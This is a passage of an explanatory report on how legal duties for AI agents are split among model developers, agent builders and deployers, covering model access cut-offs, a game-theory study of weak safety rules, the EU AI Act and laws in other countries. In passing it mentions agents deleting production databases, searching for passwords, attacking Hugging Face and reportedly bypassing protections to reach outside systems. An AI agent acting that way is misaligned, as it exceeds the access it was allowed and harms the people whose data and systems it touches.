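Builders are in a weaker position when a developer withdraws a model. Windsurf makes an AI coding tool that relied heavily on Claude. In June 2025, Anthropic cut off nearly all of its direct access to the Claude 3 models with less than five days' notice, according to Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, whom DevX's *Anthropic cuts Windsurf's access to Claude* quotes. OpenAI was reportedly buying Windsurf at the time. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan confirmed that this was the main reason, saying it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". He also mentioned a shortage of computing power, as The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access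 for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025) reports. (The purchase later fell through.)

Windsurf immediately removed direct access to the affected models for users on its free plan or a trial, and offered Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at a 25% discount to reduce the strain, according to Neowin's *Anthropic cuts off Windsurf's Claude 3.x access*.

#### Limits on other companies' harnesses

In 2026, Anthropic restricted a different kind of access, the use of Claude subscriptions with a fixed monthly price to run agents in harnesses that Anthropic didn't make. *Tell HN*, a post on the forum Hacker News, reproduces an email in which Anthropic told subscribers that their subscriptions would stop covering this use on 4 April, starting with OpenClaw. They could still use such harnesses if they paid for the usage separately.

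Cost seems to have been the reason. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) notes that a person may send a few hundred prompts a day, while a coding agent can send thousands of requests. In May, Anthropic announced that subscriptions would cover outside harnesses again, but only up to a separate monthly credit. OpenAI used the occasion to offer new business customers two free months of Codex.

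The change was due to start on 15 June. Zed (2026), which makes a code editor that can run Claude Code, called the details "hard to parse" and had to prepare its confused customers with a guide. Anthropic then paused the change on the day it was due to start. According to Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026), use through third-party apps continued to count against the ordinary subscription limits.

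According to the timeline in *Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown*, a post on a personal blog, Google also restricted the accounts of some Gemini subscribers without warning in February because they had used OpenClaw.

#### Fable 5 disappears for two weeks

Governments can also make a model unavailable. On 12 June 2026, the White House ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended both models for everyone. Willison (2026) had a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute, and between one greeting and the next, the friendly replies were replaced by an error message recommending Claude Opus 4.8. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustration among security and technology companies. Anthropic restored Fable 5 about two weeks later, after the government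 relaxed the controls (Fortune, 2026).

The suspension shows that a developer can, within minutes, stop every agent that runs on one of its hosted models. No builder has that power over other companies' products. It could be valuable if a model turned out to be dangerous, but using it also stops agents that are working safely, including those that defend against attacks.

Each of these restrictions could make agents less safe, although none was a response to a badly built agent. A builder that loses access to its model has to switch to another, and its old test results may not apply to the new combination. A harness that automatically switches to whichever model the error message recommends could be running an untested agent a minute later. Developers should give as much notice as they can, and builders should test a replacement before they need one. OpenAI gave Cursor eleven weeks' notice,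 which is far more useful than five days.

### The case for model developers

The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, stresses the role of model developers. In a talk about the group's research, Staes-Polet, in *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*, makes an argument with roughly these steps:

1. Duties should reflect each party's expertise, resources and access to information.
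2. Model developers have especially large resources and technical expertise.
3. Model developers therefore have a particular responsibility, although builders and deployers have duties too.

For example, a developer would map the general ways an agent could cause harm. The builder would turn these into specific scenarios, and the deployer might only have to fill in a form. Market concentration strengthens the argument for acting at the developer level, because one improvement in training can protect the customers of many builders.

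A developer can be an expert on its model without knowing where people use it. Anthropic had no way to know that a powerful token was stored on a PocketOS computer. It could still train its models to leave credentials unrelated to their task alone, but training only makes such an accident less likely.

A harder objection is that some harm arises only when agents interact, even though no single output is harmful by itself. For instance, two shops' pricing agents might keep reacting to each other until both shops charge far too much. Gardhouse and Oueslati, also of The Future Society, discuss such risks in *The EU AI Act Is Not Ready for Agents*. They write that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models leaves it unclear whether model developers have any responsibility for them. In *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Nugteren focuses on agents that interact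 across company boundaries and stresses that decisions about design and deployment are spread along the chain. Developers could test how copies of their own models behave together, but they can't test every combination with other companies' agents.

A broad duty would also give developers a reason to monitor their customers closely and turn away any that seem risky. Some of those customers are competitors, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether a developer believed a rival's harness was dangerous or was using safety as an excuse. The duty would therefore need some protection against unfair cut-offs, such as a required notice period or a right of appeal.

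### The case for builders and deployers

The opposing argument begins with the fact that a model and an agent are different things. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents* warns companies that a model developer's compliance work doesn't cover an agent they build on the model. (AAIF is the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body whose founders include OpenAI and Anthropic. Both benefit if builders carry their share of the burden.)

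Meyers and colleagues argue that many of an agent's risks come from the combination of its autonomy and the setting in which it works. The deployer defines that setting, along with the agent's goals and limits, so it has more control than it would over other kinds of AI system and is particularly well placed to choose suitable permissions and supervision. Meyers and colleagues favour shared duties overall, but if whoever can most easily prevent a harm ought to do so, the duty falls mainly on the people who configure the agent.

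The two deleted databases fit this argument well, because narrower access could have protected the data without any retraining.

However, the same accidents also show why relying on deployers is not enough. Customers can restrict an agent's access without understanding how the model works, but they have to know which access is dangerous. Jason Lemkin's team did not, and a small business that fills in a template may not either. The builder is usually in a better position, because one safe default can protect thousands of customers. Many builders still leave customers to set the restrictions. Staufer and colleagues found that seven of the 13 enterprise platforms describe optional guardrails but document no sandbox or other containment.

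Agent builders can limit the damage from a prompt injection, but those that rent their model can't train it to resist one. They also can't easily discover a dangerous tendency that appears once in 100,000 runs, though a developer with many customers might notice it. The case for relying on builders to prevent harm is strongest for accidents that depend on the agent's access and settings, and builders should bear more of the burden than their customers.

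### The case for sharing duties along the chain

In a paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank, Meyers and colleagues propose "accountability across the value chain", where the value chain is all the companies that contribute to a product. They accept that one company should have the main responsibility before release, because otherwise several companies would carry out the same checks. After release, though, problems arise that nobody predicted, and the information needed to fix them is spread across companies. If the law gives each company a fixed role, companies may spend their effort arguing about who was responsible.

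Meyers and colleagues conclude that each company in the chain should make sure that all of them have the information they need to meet their obligations and deal with incidents quickly. A user or an authority could then expect an answer from any of them. After the PocketOS deletion, for example, Railway would have had a record of the request and Cursor might have had a record of the steps that led to it, but neither record alone would explain the whole accident.

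They also want companies to share incident information more widely, following the examples of the CVE system, a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and a US aviation programme that collects safety reports from across the industry. If one builder reported that its agent had searched for passwords, others could check their own products before the same thing happened there.

If everyone shares a duty, nobody may perform it, which is the problem of many hands again. Meyers and colleagues partly address this by allowing the law to give specific duties to particular companies where there is good reason. But they acknowledge that the EU's current rules on sharing information after release don't specify what happens to a company that fails to share it. Without a penalty or a way to settle disputes, the proposal depends heavily on goodwill.

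Competitors may have little goodwill toward each other. Anthropic supplied Windsurf while selling its own coding agent, so if Windsurf had given Anthropic a full account of its failures, it would also have revealed information about its customers to a rival. Meyers and colleagues propose protection for trade secrets and clear guidance on what competitors may tell each other. Amazon and Microsoft, which both host AI models on their platforms, supported the project, though the paper states that its views are the authors' own. Flexible principles probably suit such companies better than detailed rules.

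Sharing information also does more to prevent a repeat of an accident than to prevent the first one. Someone still needed to restrict the PocketOS token before the agent found it. The three arguments are therefore easier to combine than they seem. Developers can be responsible for training and for warning customers about changes, builders for safe defaults and permission checks, and deployers for their own passwords and data. A duty to share information would then help where these responsibilities overlap or leave gaps.

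### How a weak safety rule can backfire

A government that wants to enforce such duties has to decide whom to regulate. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) use game theory to show that setting a modest safety standard for the companies that put AI to use, but none for model developers, can make products less safe than having no rule at all.

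Their simplest game has a regulator, a developer of a general-purpose model and a downstream firm that adapts it, such as an agent builder. The moves are as follows:

1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the developer, the builder or both.
2. The two firms agree how to split the revenue. The developer gets a share δ and the builder gets the rest.
3. The developer brings the technology to a safety level β₀, at a cost of c₀β₀².
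4. The builder raises it to a final level β₁, at a cost of c₁(β₁ − β₀)².

Safer products earn more, so the total revenue is rβ₁. The profits are:

developer: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

builder: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

If either firm walks away, both earn nothing. Each firm maximises its own profit, and the developer can predict how the builder will respond.

Suppose that r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1 and the firms split the revenue equally. With no rule, the builder adds 0.25 to whatever level of safety it receives, because adding more would cost it more than the extra revenue it would earn. The developer also contributes 0.25, for the same reason. The final level is 0.5, and each firm makes a profit of 0.1875.

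Now the regulator requires the builder to reach a safety level of 0.4, which the product already exceeds. The developer can then contribute nothing and leave the builder to meet the requirement alone. The builder accepts this because it still makes a small profit of 0.04. The developer loses 0.05 in revenue but saves 0.0625 in costs, so it gains 0.0125. Safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

Without the rule, the developer would not have done this, because the builder would have added only its usual 0.25 and the developer's revenue would have dropped by half. The rule guarantees that someone else will make up most of the shortfall.

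The same formulas give the results of other rules, with the revenue still split equally.

| Rule | Developer's contribution | Final safety | Developer's profit | Builder's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Builder must reach 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Builder must reach 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
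| Developer must reach 0.5 and builder 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In this example, a minimum for the builder lowers safety only if it is between 0.375 and 0.5. A lower minimum has no effect, and a higher one raises safety, although the developer then takes all of the builder's profit. A "weak" minimum is therefore one slightly below the level the firms would have reached anyway.

Laufer and colleagues prove that in this type of game, as long as both firms get part of the revenue, there is always some minimum safety level that reduces safety when imposed on the builder alone. The drop can be small. In their worked example, in which the firms also renegotiate the revenue split, a minimum of 0.49 reduces safety from 0.5 to 0.49. The range of minimums that reduce safety shrinks as the builder's share of the revenue grows.

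Regulating both the model developer and the agent builder can increase both firms' profits. Both would gain if both invested more, but the builder moves last and is tempted to do less than it promised once the developer has paid for its part. A rule that binds both firms removes that temptation. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies call for regulation.

In simulations of nearly 50,000 games in which the firms invest in performance as well as safety, rules requiring slightly less safety than the firms would choose without regulation also backfired. In a separate example with one developer and three downstream firms, a rule that applied only to the downstream firms made two of the three products less safe.

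These results depend on assumptions that fit agents only in part. In the game, safety is a single quantity, so the builder can make up for anything the developer leaves out. In reality, a builder that rents a model can't train away a dangerous tendency. The game also assumes that the builder never makes the technology less safe, but a real builder can do so by giving an agent access to a live database. Finally, it assumes that customers pay more for every improvement in safety and that the regulator can measure safety exactly, but real buyers often can't tell whether an agent is safe or has just been lucky so far.

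The game also leaves out some reasons for a developer to keep investing, such as its reputation and the agents it sells under its own name. Laufer and colleagues reached their results through proofs and simulations, without data from real companies. The results give regulators a good reason to consider a safety minimum for developers as well as builders, but they don't include an estimate of how much a rule for builders alone would reduce safety.

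## How regulation divides duties between model and agent

In the game that Laufer and colleagues analyse, a regulator can set rules for the developer, the builder or both. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that takes effect in stages, regulates both, with one set of duties for suppliers of models and another for suppliers of systems built on them. Elsewhere, some laws apply only to model developers, and others apply to any business that offers or uses an agent.

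### How the AI Act covers agents

The AI Act has no legal category for agents, but the European Commission considers two existing definitions enough to cover them. The first is of a general-purpose AI model, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The second is of an AI system, which is machine-based, works with some autonomy, and infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence its surroundings. An agent typically contains a general-purpose model, and it counts as a system because it usually also has some form of interface.

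When a company builds an agent on another company's model, EU law regulates the model and the agent separately, as Nannini, Smith and colleagues explain in *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026). The model's provider and the agent's provider each have their own duties, and a deployer has further duties.

| Role in the Act | Usually | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Model developer | Document the model, inform builders, respect copyright, publish a summary of the training data |
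| Provider of an AI system | Agent builder | Avoid banned practices and make clear that people are dealing with AI; for high-risk uses, also manage risks, keep logs and allow human oversight |
| Deployer | Business using the agent | For high-risk uses, follow the provider's instructions, supervise the system and keep its logs |

One firm can be the model provider, system provider and deployer at once, as OpenAI is when its own staff use ChatGPT Agent at work. For Breeze, OpenAI is the model provider, HubSpot is the system provider and the subscribing business is the deployer. Someone who uses Dot to seek a refund for their own television has no role under the EU AI Act, because its definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use.

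The duties for systems depend mostly on what the agent is for. Nannini and colleagues work out which rules apply from the field an agent works in, the actions it takes and whose rights those actions affect. They point out that an agent's basic design is of little help because most agents share the same one, a language model that calls tools. A customer-service agent that processes refunds mainly has to meet the transparency rules. If the same agent feeds into decisions about credit, it becomes a high-risk system. A coding agent may also fall under the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law, if its code ends up in digital products. They advise builders to start by listing all of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people.

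In every field, the AI Act bans systems that harmfully manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities. The Commission notes that an agent may need safeguards in its design to avoid doing either.

The Act also takes some account of agents in its rules for models. A model has "systemic risk" if its capabilities could cause serious harm across the EU, and the Act presumes this when training took more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that level and says the model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive. Providers of such models must assess and reduce risks, including those from using the models in agents.

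### What a model provider owes to builders

Builders need information about a model they didn't train. *General-purpose AI models*, a guide from the international law firm CMS, says the provider must keep its technical information up to date and tell builders enough about the model's capabilities and limitations for them to integrate it safely and meet their own legal duties.

An annex to the EU's AI Act lists the minimum information a model's provider must give to builders who integrate the model into their own systems. It includes the tasks the model is meant for, the kinds of system it suits, its acceptable use policy and its licence. The provider must also describe the model's architecture, number of parameters, input and output formats, and context window. It must explain what a builder needs to integrate the model, what type of data the model was trained on and where that data came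 from. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models also promise to answer builders' reasonable requests for more information, normally within 14 days.

The disclosure duty gives an agent builder some useful information, such as the size of the context window, which matters for compaction. The annex doesn't specifically mention how often the model misuses tools or how well it resists prompt injection, though a builder could argue that these are "limitations" the provider has to disclose. Arguing that the list includes a notice period would be much harder, so the duty would probably not have helped Windsurf when it lost most of its access to Claude with less than five days' notice.

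Builders that use open models may be entitled to less information. The Act exempts models under a free and open-source licence from this duty, unless they pose systemic risk. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, explains that such a licence must let people access, use, modify and redistribute the model, although it may include reasonable safety restrictions. A builder can therefore have full control of an open-weight model without being owed any documentation by the model's developer.

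### What applies when

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices, such as harmful manipulation |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules for systems that interact with people or generate content; enforcement against model providers |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses, such as hiring and credit |
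| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in products with their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices |

At the end of 2026, an agent builder must follow the bans and the transparency rules, but a builder whose agent ranks job applicants has another year before the high-risk duties begin. Other laws already apply, including the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect people.

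Builders of high-risk agents may need that time. The Act's requirements are general, and European standards bodies are still writing the technical standards that will give them practical detail. Nannini and colleagues reported in April that most of the drafts had not yet reached public consultation, although the standards bodies aimed to finish by the end of 2026. Better standards may not solve another problem the paper identifies, which is that some agents change their behaviour over time, for example as they accumulate memories of earlier tasks. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the Act's requirements if its provider can't trace those changes.

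Guidance on agents is still sparse, and the Commission calls its own thinking on them preliminary. In November, the AI Act's Advisory Forum, which brings together companies and civil society groups, discussed agents as one possible topic for future work, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

### The AI Office starts asking questions

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules for models, sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler describes the requests as less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggests. His firm represents model providers in the EU, and he found the Office very cooperative before August. The Office now expects providers to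 have checked whether the rules cover them, prepared their documents, appointed a representative, and either signed the code of practice or found another way to comply. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions.

The Office also opened a channel for agent builders and other downstream companies to report problems. A builder that doesn't get the information it needs about a model can now complain to the Office as well as to its supplier, although a small company may hesitate to report a supplier it depends on.

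The Commission then asked two model developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, about recent safety incidents involving agents. According to a Rapporteur news report summarised by Uuk, the questions cover how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies have changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. The Commission also wants to know more about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, has warned that incidents like the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents often cross borders and will probably recur.

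Besides requesting information, the Office can evaluate a model itself, order its withdrawal from the EU market, and fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In an open letter that Uuk describes, The Future Society and other groups urged EU leaders to use all of these powers if necessary. They also want the EU to verify companies' claims about their models, because the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. Requests for information have the same weakness, since the company being questioned supplies the evidence.

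Which regulator supervises an agent product depends partly on who developed its model. National authorities supervise most AI systems, but when the same company develops both the model and the system, the AI Office can supervise both. It could therefore examine all of ChatGPT Agent, whereas for a similar agent built on another company's model, the AI Office would supervise the model and a national authority would supervise the rest.

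### The one-third rule

Some builders train their models further. Under the Commission's guidelines of 18 July 2025, a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines' rough test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

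If the original training took 6×10^24 operations, the threshold is 2×10^24. A builder that tunes the model on its customers' support tickets with 3×10^22 operations uses 1.5% of the threshold, so it remains outside the rule. It would take 67 such rounds of tuning to exceed the threshold. Orrick notes that the guidelines leave open whether repeated modifications add up, and recommends keeping a running total.

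The builder may not know how much computing power the original model took, because developers often keep this secret. In that case, CMS explains, the builder can use a third of the level at which the Commission presumes that a model is general-purpose. That level is 10^23 operations, so the threshold falls to about 3.3×10^22, and the same tuning job is still just outside the rule. For a model with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3×10^24.

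Cursor's Composer 2.5 is a much clearer case. Cursor attributed 85% of the computing power behind the model to its own additional training, which leaves 15% for the original Kimi K2.5. Cursor's modification therefore took 5.7 times as much computing power as the original, or 17 times the threshold. If these figures are right and Cursor offers the model in the EU, Cursor is almost certainly the provider of a modified model. If the original took 6×10^24 operations, as in the example, Cursor would have added 3.4×10^25.

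CMS says that a builder that crosses the threshold has obligations only for its modification, so it would add details of the new training data and methods to the existing documents. This is sensible for Composer, since Cursor may not know exactly how Moonshot trained Kimi. The duties are heavier if the original model has systemic risk. Orrick explains that the modified model is then presumed to have systemic risk too, and that the builder must notify the Commission and manage those risks.

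The guidelines explain how the Commission interprets the Act, but they do not bind the courts. The Commission can also revise them without changing the law, so a builder near the threshold should check the current version before relying on this arithmetic.

#### Does a better harness count?

A harness can greatly improve what a model achieves without any training, so a measure based on training compute would count the harness builder's contribution as zero. Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, scored far higher on CORE-Bench in Claude Code than in CORE-Agent.

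Such a builder should arguably still count as a model provider. The main test in the guidelines is a significant change in capabilities, and Orrick stresses that computing power is only one indication of it. Nearly doubling the success rate with a harness looks like a significant change.

The argument probably fails, because the test applies to modifications of the model, and Claude Code and the weaker harness use the same trained network. CMS describes a system as a model plus other components, such as a user interface, and a harness fits that description well. So the one-third rule almost certainly doesn't apply to a builder that only writes software around a model, however good the software is. The builder still has the duties of a system provider, but those are light unless the use is high-risk.

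The legal result therefore depends on how a builder achieves an improvement. Cursor trained Composer to summarise its own history, and that training counts towards the threshold. Another builder could get similar summaries by having the harness prompt the model for them, which would not count. A regulator concerned about capability would want to look at both methods, but the Act does so only indirectly, by requiring providers of systemic-risk models to consider how others might use their models in agents.

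#### Small changes, unclear duties

Neither the Act nor the guidelines state who must update a model's documentation after a modification below the threshold, even though tuning on new data can give the model new biases or risks. Orrick infers that the duty stays with the original provider, even though that company didn't make the change and the builder has no legal duty to report it. There may be an exception if the builder markets the modified model under its own name. The builder would then become the provider and could take on more duties than it expects.

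Orrick advises model providers to deal with this in their contracts, for example by requiring builders to report modifications, allowing audits and limiting the kinds of tuning builders may do. That works for models under commercial licences but is much harder for open-source models, because a developer that imposes too many restrictions could lose its exemption.

### Three hard cases

#### A builder that rents its model

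In its early days, Manus built its agent around Claude, along with some lightly tuned Qwen models. A company like this is the provider of an AI system if it offers the agent in the EU under its own name, even if its offices are in Asia. Anthropic is the provider of Claude, and Alibaba remains the provider of Qwen unless the tuning was far heavier than a start-up could normally afford.

The builder's main duty today is transparency. The builder must design the agent so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. These people can include those who never chose to use the product, such as a plumber who gets an email from an agent asking for a quote. The Act places this duty on the system's provider, so an enterprise platform that leaves disclosure to its customers and gives them no simple way to do it could have trouble complying.

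Outside high-risk uses, the Act doesn't require the builder to test whether its agent deletes files or leaks passwords. Coding isn't on the list of high-risk uses, so an accident like the PocketOS deletion would mostly fall outside the Act's safety requirements. CMS suggests that builders keep a record of how they integrated the model, what they did about its limitations and why their modifications don't make them a model provider. This is good advice, but it doesn't include testing the agent's safety.

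#### A customer that turns a general agent to hiring

Suppose a retailer subscribes to a general office agent and has it read job applications, rank the candidates and send rejections. Nannini and colleagues list recruitment agents of this kind as high-risk. If the builder sold the agent for recruitment, the builder would be the provider of a high-risk system and the retailer would be its deployer.

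But this builder sold a general assistant. Under the Act, anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over as its provider. The retailer would then be both provider and deployer. From December 2027 it would need a risk management process, technical documentation and a formal assessment that the system meets the requirements, even though it can't fully inspect the software.

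The builder would still have to cooperate and give the retailer the information it needs. But the builder doesn't have to hand over the documentation if it has clearly specified, even in one sentence of its terms of use, that customers must not turn its agent into a high-risk system. The customer can then have all the duties of a provider but little of the information needed to meet them.

Forbidding a use in its terms shouldn't protect a builder that advertises that use. Under the Act, a system's purpose depends on the provider's instructions, sales material and public statements. Ji used reviewing a batch of CVs as one example of how Manus works. A builder that advertised this task but ruled it out in its terms would be in a weak position.

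Whether an agent is high-risk also depends heavily on what the retailer asks it to do. An agent that ranks job applicants is clearly high-risk, but one that only books interview rooms probably isn't, because it doesn't evaluate anyone. With a general-purpose agent, the user can go from booking rooms to ranking applicants by typing another sentence, and the builder might never find out.

From 2 December 2027, some deployers of high-risk systems, mainly public bodies and companies that provide public services, must also assess how a system will affect people's fundamental rights before they start using it. Uuk reports that the Commission has published a draft template for this assessment and is taking comments until 15 January 2027. A town council that used an agent to rank applicants would need the assessment, but an ordinary retailer normally would not.

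#### A volunteer-made harness with the user's own model access

The hardest case is a free harness written by volunteers, such as OpenClaw in its original form. The user installs it on a laptop and connects it to a model through a personal account with the model's developer.

The developer has its usual duties for the model, but the volunteers may have none. The Act largely exempts free and open-source systems unless they are high-risk or fall under the bans or transparency rules. It also treats a product as on the market only if someone supplies it in the course of a commercial activity. Unpaid volunteers who publish code could argue that their activity isn't commercial, though the argument is weaker if they sell support or a paid version. They could also argue that a harness without a model is only a component, since it can't infer anything until the user connects one.

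The user completes the system but has no duties as a deployer when running it for personal errands. This could leave nobody with system-level duties for an agent that has access to someone's email, files and bank account. Only the rules for the model would then apply, and the model's developer may not know which harness its customer uses.

If a business installs the same software, it becomes a deployer. It may also become the provider, because it has assembled a system and put it into service for its own use. Being the provider would add little work if the system answers questions about opening hours. But if it ranks job applicants, the business would have every duty of a high-risk provider, with no system supplier to share them.

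### Outside the EU

Most of the rules below are narrower than the AI Act or have no legal force of their own. They also differ in whether they cover a company that builds agents on another company's model.

| Place | Main rules | Is a builder without its own model covered? |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Existing financial, consumer and data protection law | Yes, depending on what the agent does |
| California | Frontier-model law, since January 2026 | No |
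| New York | Frontier-model law, from January 2027 | No |
| US Congress | Pending bills | Depends on the bill |
| Singapore | Voluntary framework for agents | Yes, but it isn't binding |
| China | Rules for generative AI services, since August 2023 | Yes, if it serves the public |

#### The United Kingdom

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. Its regulators apply the laws they already enforce, and in autumn 2026 four of them began to coordinate their approach to personal agents. The four, which work together in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), are the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Information Commission (ICO) and the communications regulator Ofcom. Their joint statement of 30 October, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), covers how existing law applies to these agents and what each regulator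 is doing about them. In a letter of 16 November (DRCF, 2026), they told ministers, including the Chancellor, about this work and what they expect from firms that bring personal agents to market, but neither the statement nor the letter is a new law.

The FCA gave more detail later that month in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which addresses technology companies and social media platforms as well as financial firms. According to Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, the FCA's main concern is agents that go beyond giving information to move money, arrange loans or make investment decisions. A company may need authorisation for such activities even if it calls itself a technology provider. The FCA says it will use its powers against unauthorised services if necessary.

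This approach covers a company that builds an agent on another developer's model, because the test is what the agent does for the customer. A developer that only sells access to a model would probably not be covered. Whether an agent needs authorisation can also change after launch. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an application that at first only presents financial information and later gains functions that need authorisation. Similarly, an agent that compares loans might be unregulated until an update lets it apply for loans.

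Albu reports that a regulated firm, such as a bank, and its senior managers remain responsible for an AI system whether they build it or buy it. They have to understand how much autonomy it has and what controls it needs, including in a crisis. The FCA also wants firms to prepare for customers who send agents of their own. A bank needs a way to recognise an agent, find out what its owner has allowed it to do, and decide whether to accept its payment instructions. Business Quarter explains that the FCA's options for consumers include approving every transaction or letting an agent act within fixed limits. Because people approve prompts so readily, fixed limits may well protect them better than approving every transaction.

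The FCA has also shown interest in the harness. Regulation Tomorrow (2026) describes a September FCA webpage on AI and cyber resilience that includes a section on "harness engineering". The page summarises what firms told the FCA and creates no new requirements.

Consumer law applies to businesses in every sector. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* tells businesses that they are responsible for an agent's actions just as they are for an employee's, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. The CMA can fine a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, a law firm's summary, dates the guidance to 9 March 2026 and says it is for businesses whose agents deal with customers, such as by handling refunds. A shop that deploys a refund agent therefore can't answer a complaint by blaming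 the company that built it. The builder has its own duties under consumer law if it sells the agent directly to consumers.

The ICO has so far put its questions mainly to model developers. On 8 October it announced that it had made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute about recent tests in which agents reportedly bypassed protections and reached outside systems. *AI agents* (Neely, 2026) stresses that the ICO has not found anyone in breach. The ICO also opened a six-week call for evidence, which will inform guidance and a statutory code on agents. Its director of technology regulation said an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". But the ICO acknowledged that current ways of training foundation models are technically hard to reconcile with UK data protection law, and it has raised this with the government.

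#### The United States

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations to train a foundation model. They must publish a report when they release a new such model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

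An agent builder that rents its model is outside this law, however powerful the agent. So are most builders that train models further, because the developer itself has to use that much computing power. In the Composer example, 3.4×10^25 operations of additional training would make Cursor a model provider in the EU but would reach only about a third of the Californian threshold. (Cursor's new owner, SpaceX, also trains large models of its own, and they could bring it under the law.)

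California's law also addresses much larger harms than most agent accidents cause. Its definition of catastrophic risk requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The PocketOS deletion would fall far below that threshold, so the law wouldn't have required Anthropic to report it.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's approach but sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting safety incidents. Both laws cover large developers of frontier models but not companies that only build agents on those models. Ordinary consumer protection law still applies to those companies in both states.

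Two bills in Congress show how definitions affect builders. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would have the Department of Energy evaluate advanced systems before release. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 training operations, so it mainly targets companies that train the largest models. The AI LEAD Act, from Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin, deals with liability for AI products more generally and would cover companies that design or substantially modify an AI system. That could include an agent builder without its own model.

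Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The next Congress may take a different view of AI. Uuk cites a Financial Times report that Democrats won both chambers in November, partly because voters were concerned about AI and data centres.

#### Singapore and China

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework is specifically about agents and is meant for organisations that deploy them, whether they build or buy them. It recommends that these organisations choose suitable tasks and limit an agent's access to tools and data before it starts work. They should also decide which steps need a person's approval, test and monitor the agent, and make sure users know what it can do.

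These measures address what caused the two database deletions much more directly than a threshold for training compute. A developer building on a rented model can follow nearly all of them, because they concern the harness and its permissions. But the framework is voluntary, so a company can ignore it without breaking any rule, unless it violates another law.

China's main rules for generative AI, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, have been in force since 15 August 2023. They apply to organisations and individuals that use generative AI to offer services to the public in mainland China, including through an API. This definition of a service provider doesn't depend on who trained the model, so a builder that rents a model for a public agent is responsible for the content the service generates and for protecting users' personal information.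 The measures don't apply to a company that uses an agent only internally.

Some of the paperwork depends on who made the model. Services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment and a filing with the authorities. A builder whose app directly uses a model that has already been through this process can generally complete a simpler registration with the local internet regulator instead. This saves the authorities from examining the same model again for every product. It also gives builders a strong reason to choose models already on the official list, which limits their choice of supplier.

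The measures define generative AI by the text, images, audio, video and other content it produces. This definition suits a chatbot better than an agent that books flights or changes a database. A builder could comply with every content rule and still give its agent far too much access.

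## Who is liable when an agent causes damage

Legal liability determines who pays when something goes wrong, and it doesn't always match regulatory duties. A builder can follow every rule in the AI Act and still owe a customer money, or break one and owe nothing because nobody suffered a loss. The Act doesn't give the customer of a badly built agent a right to compensation, so anyone seeking it has to rely mainly on older areas of law. The main ones are contract, negligence, product liability and the law of agency, which covers people who act on behalf of others.

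### A €40,000 payment

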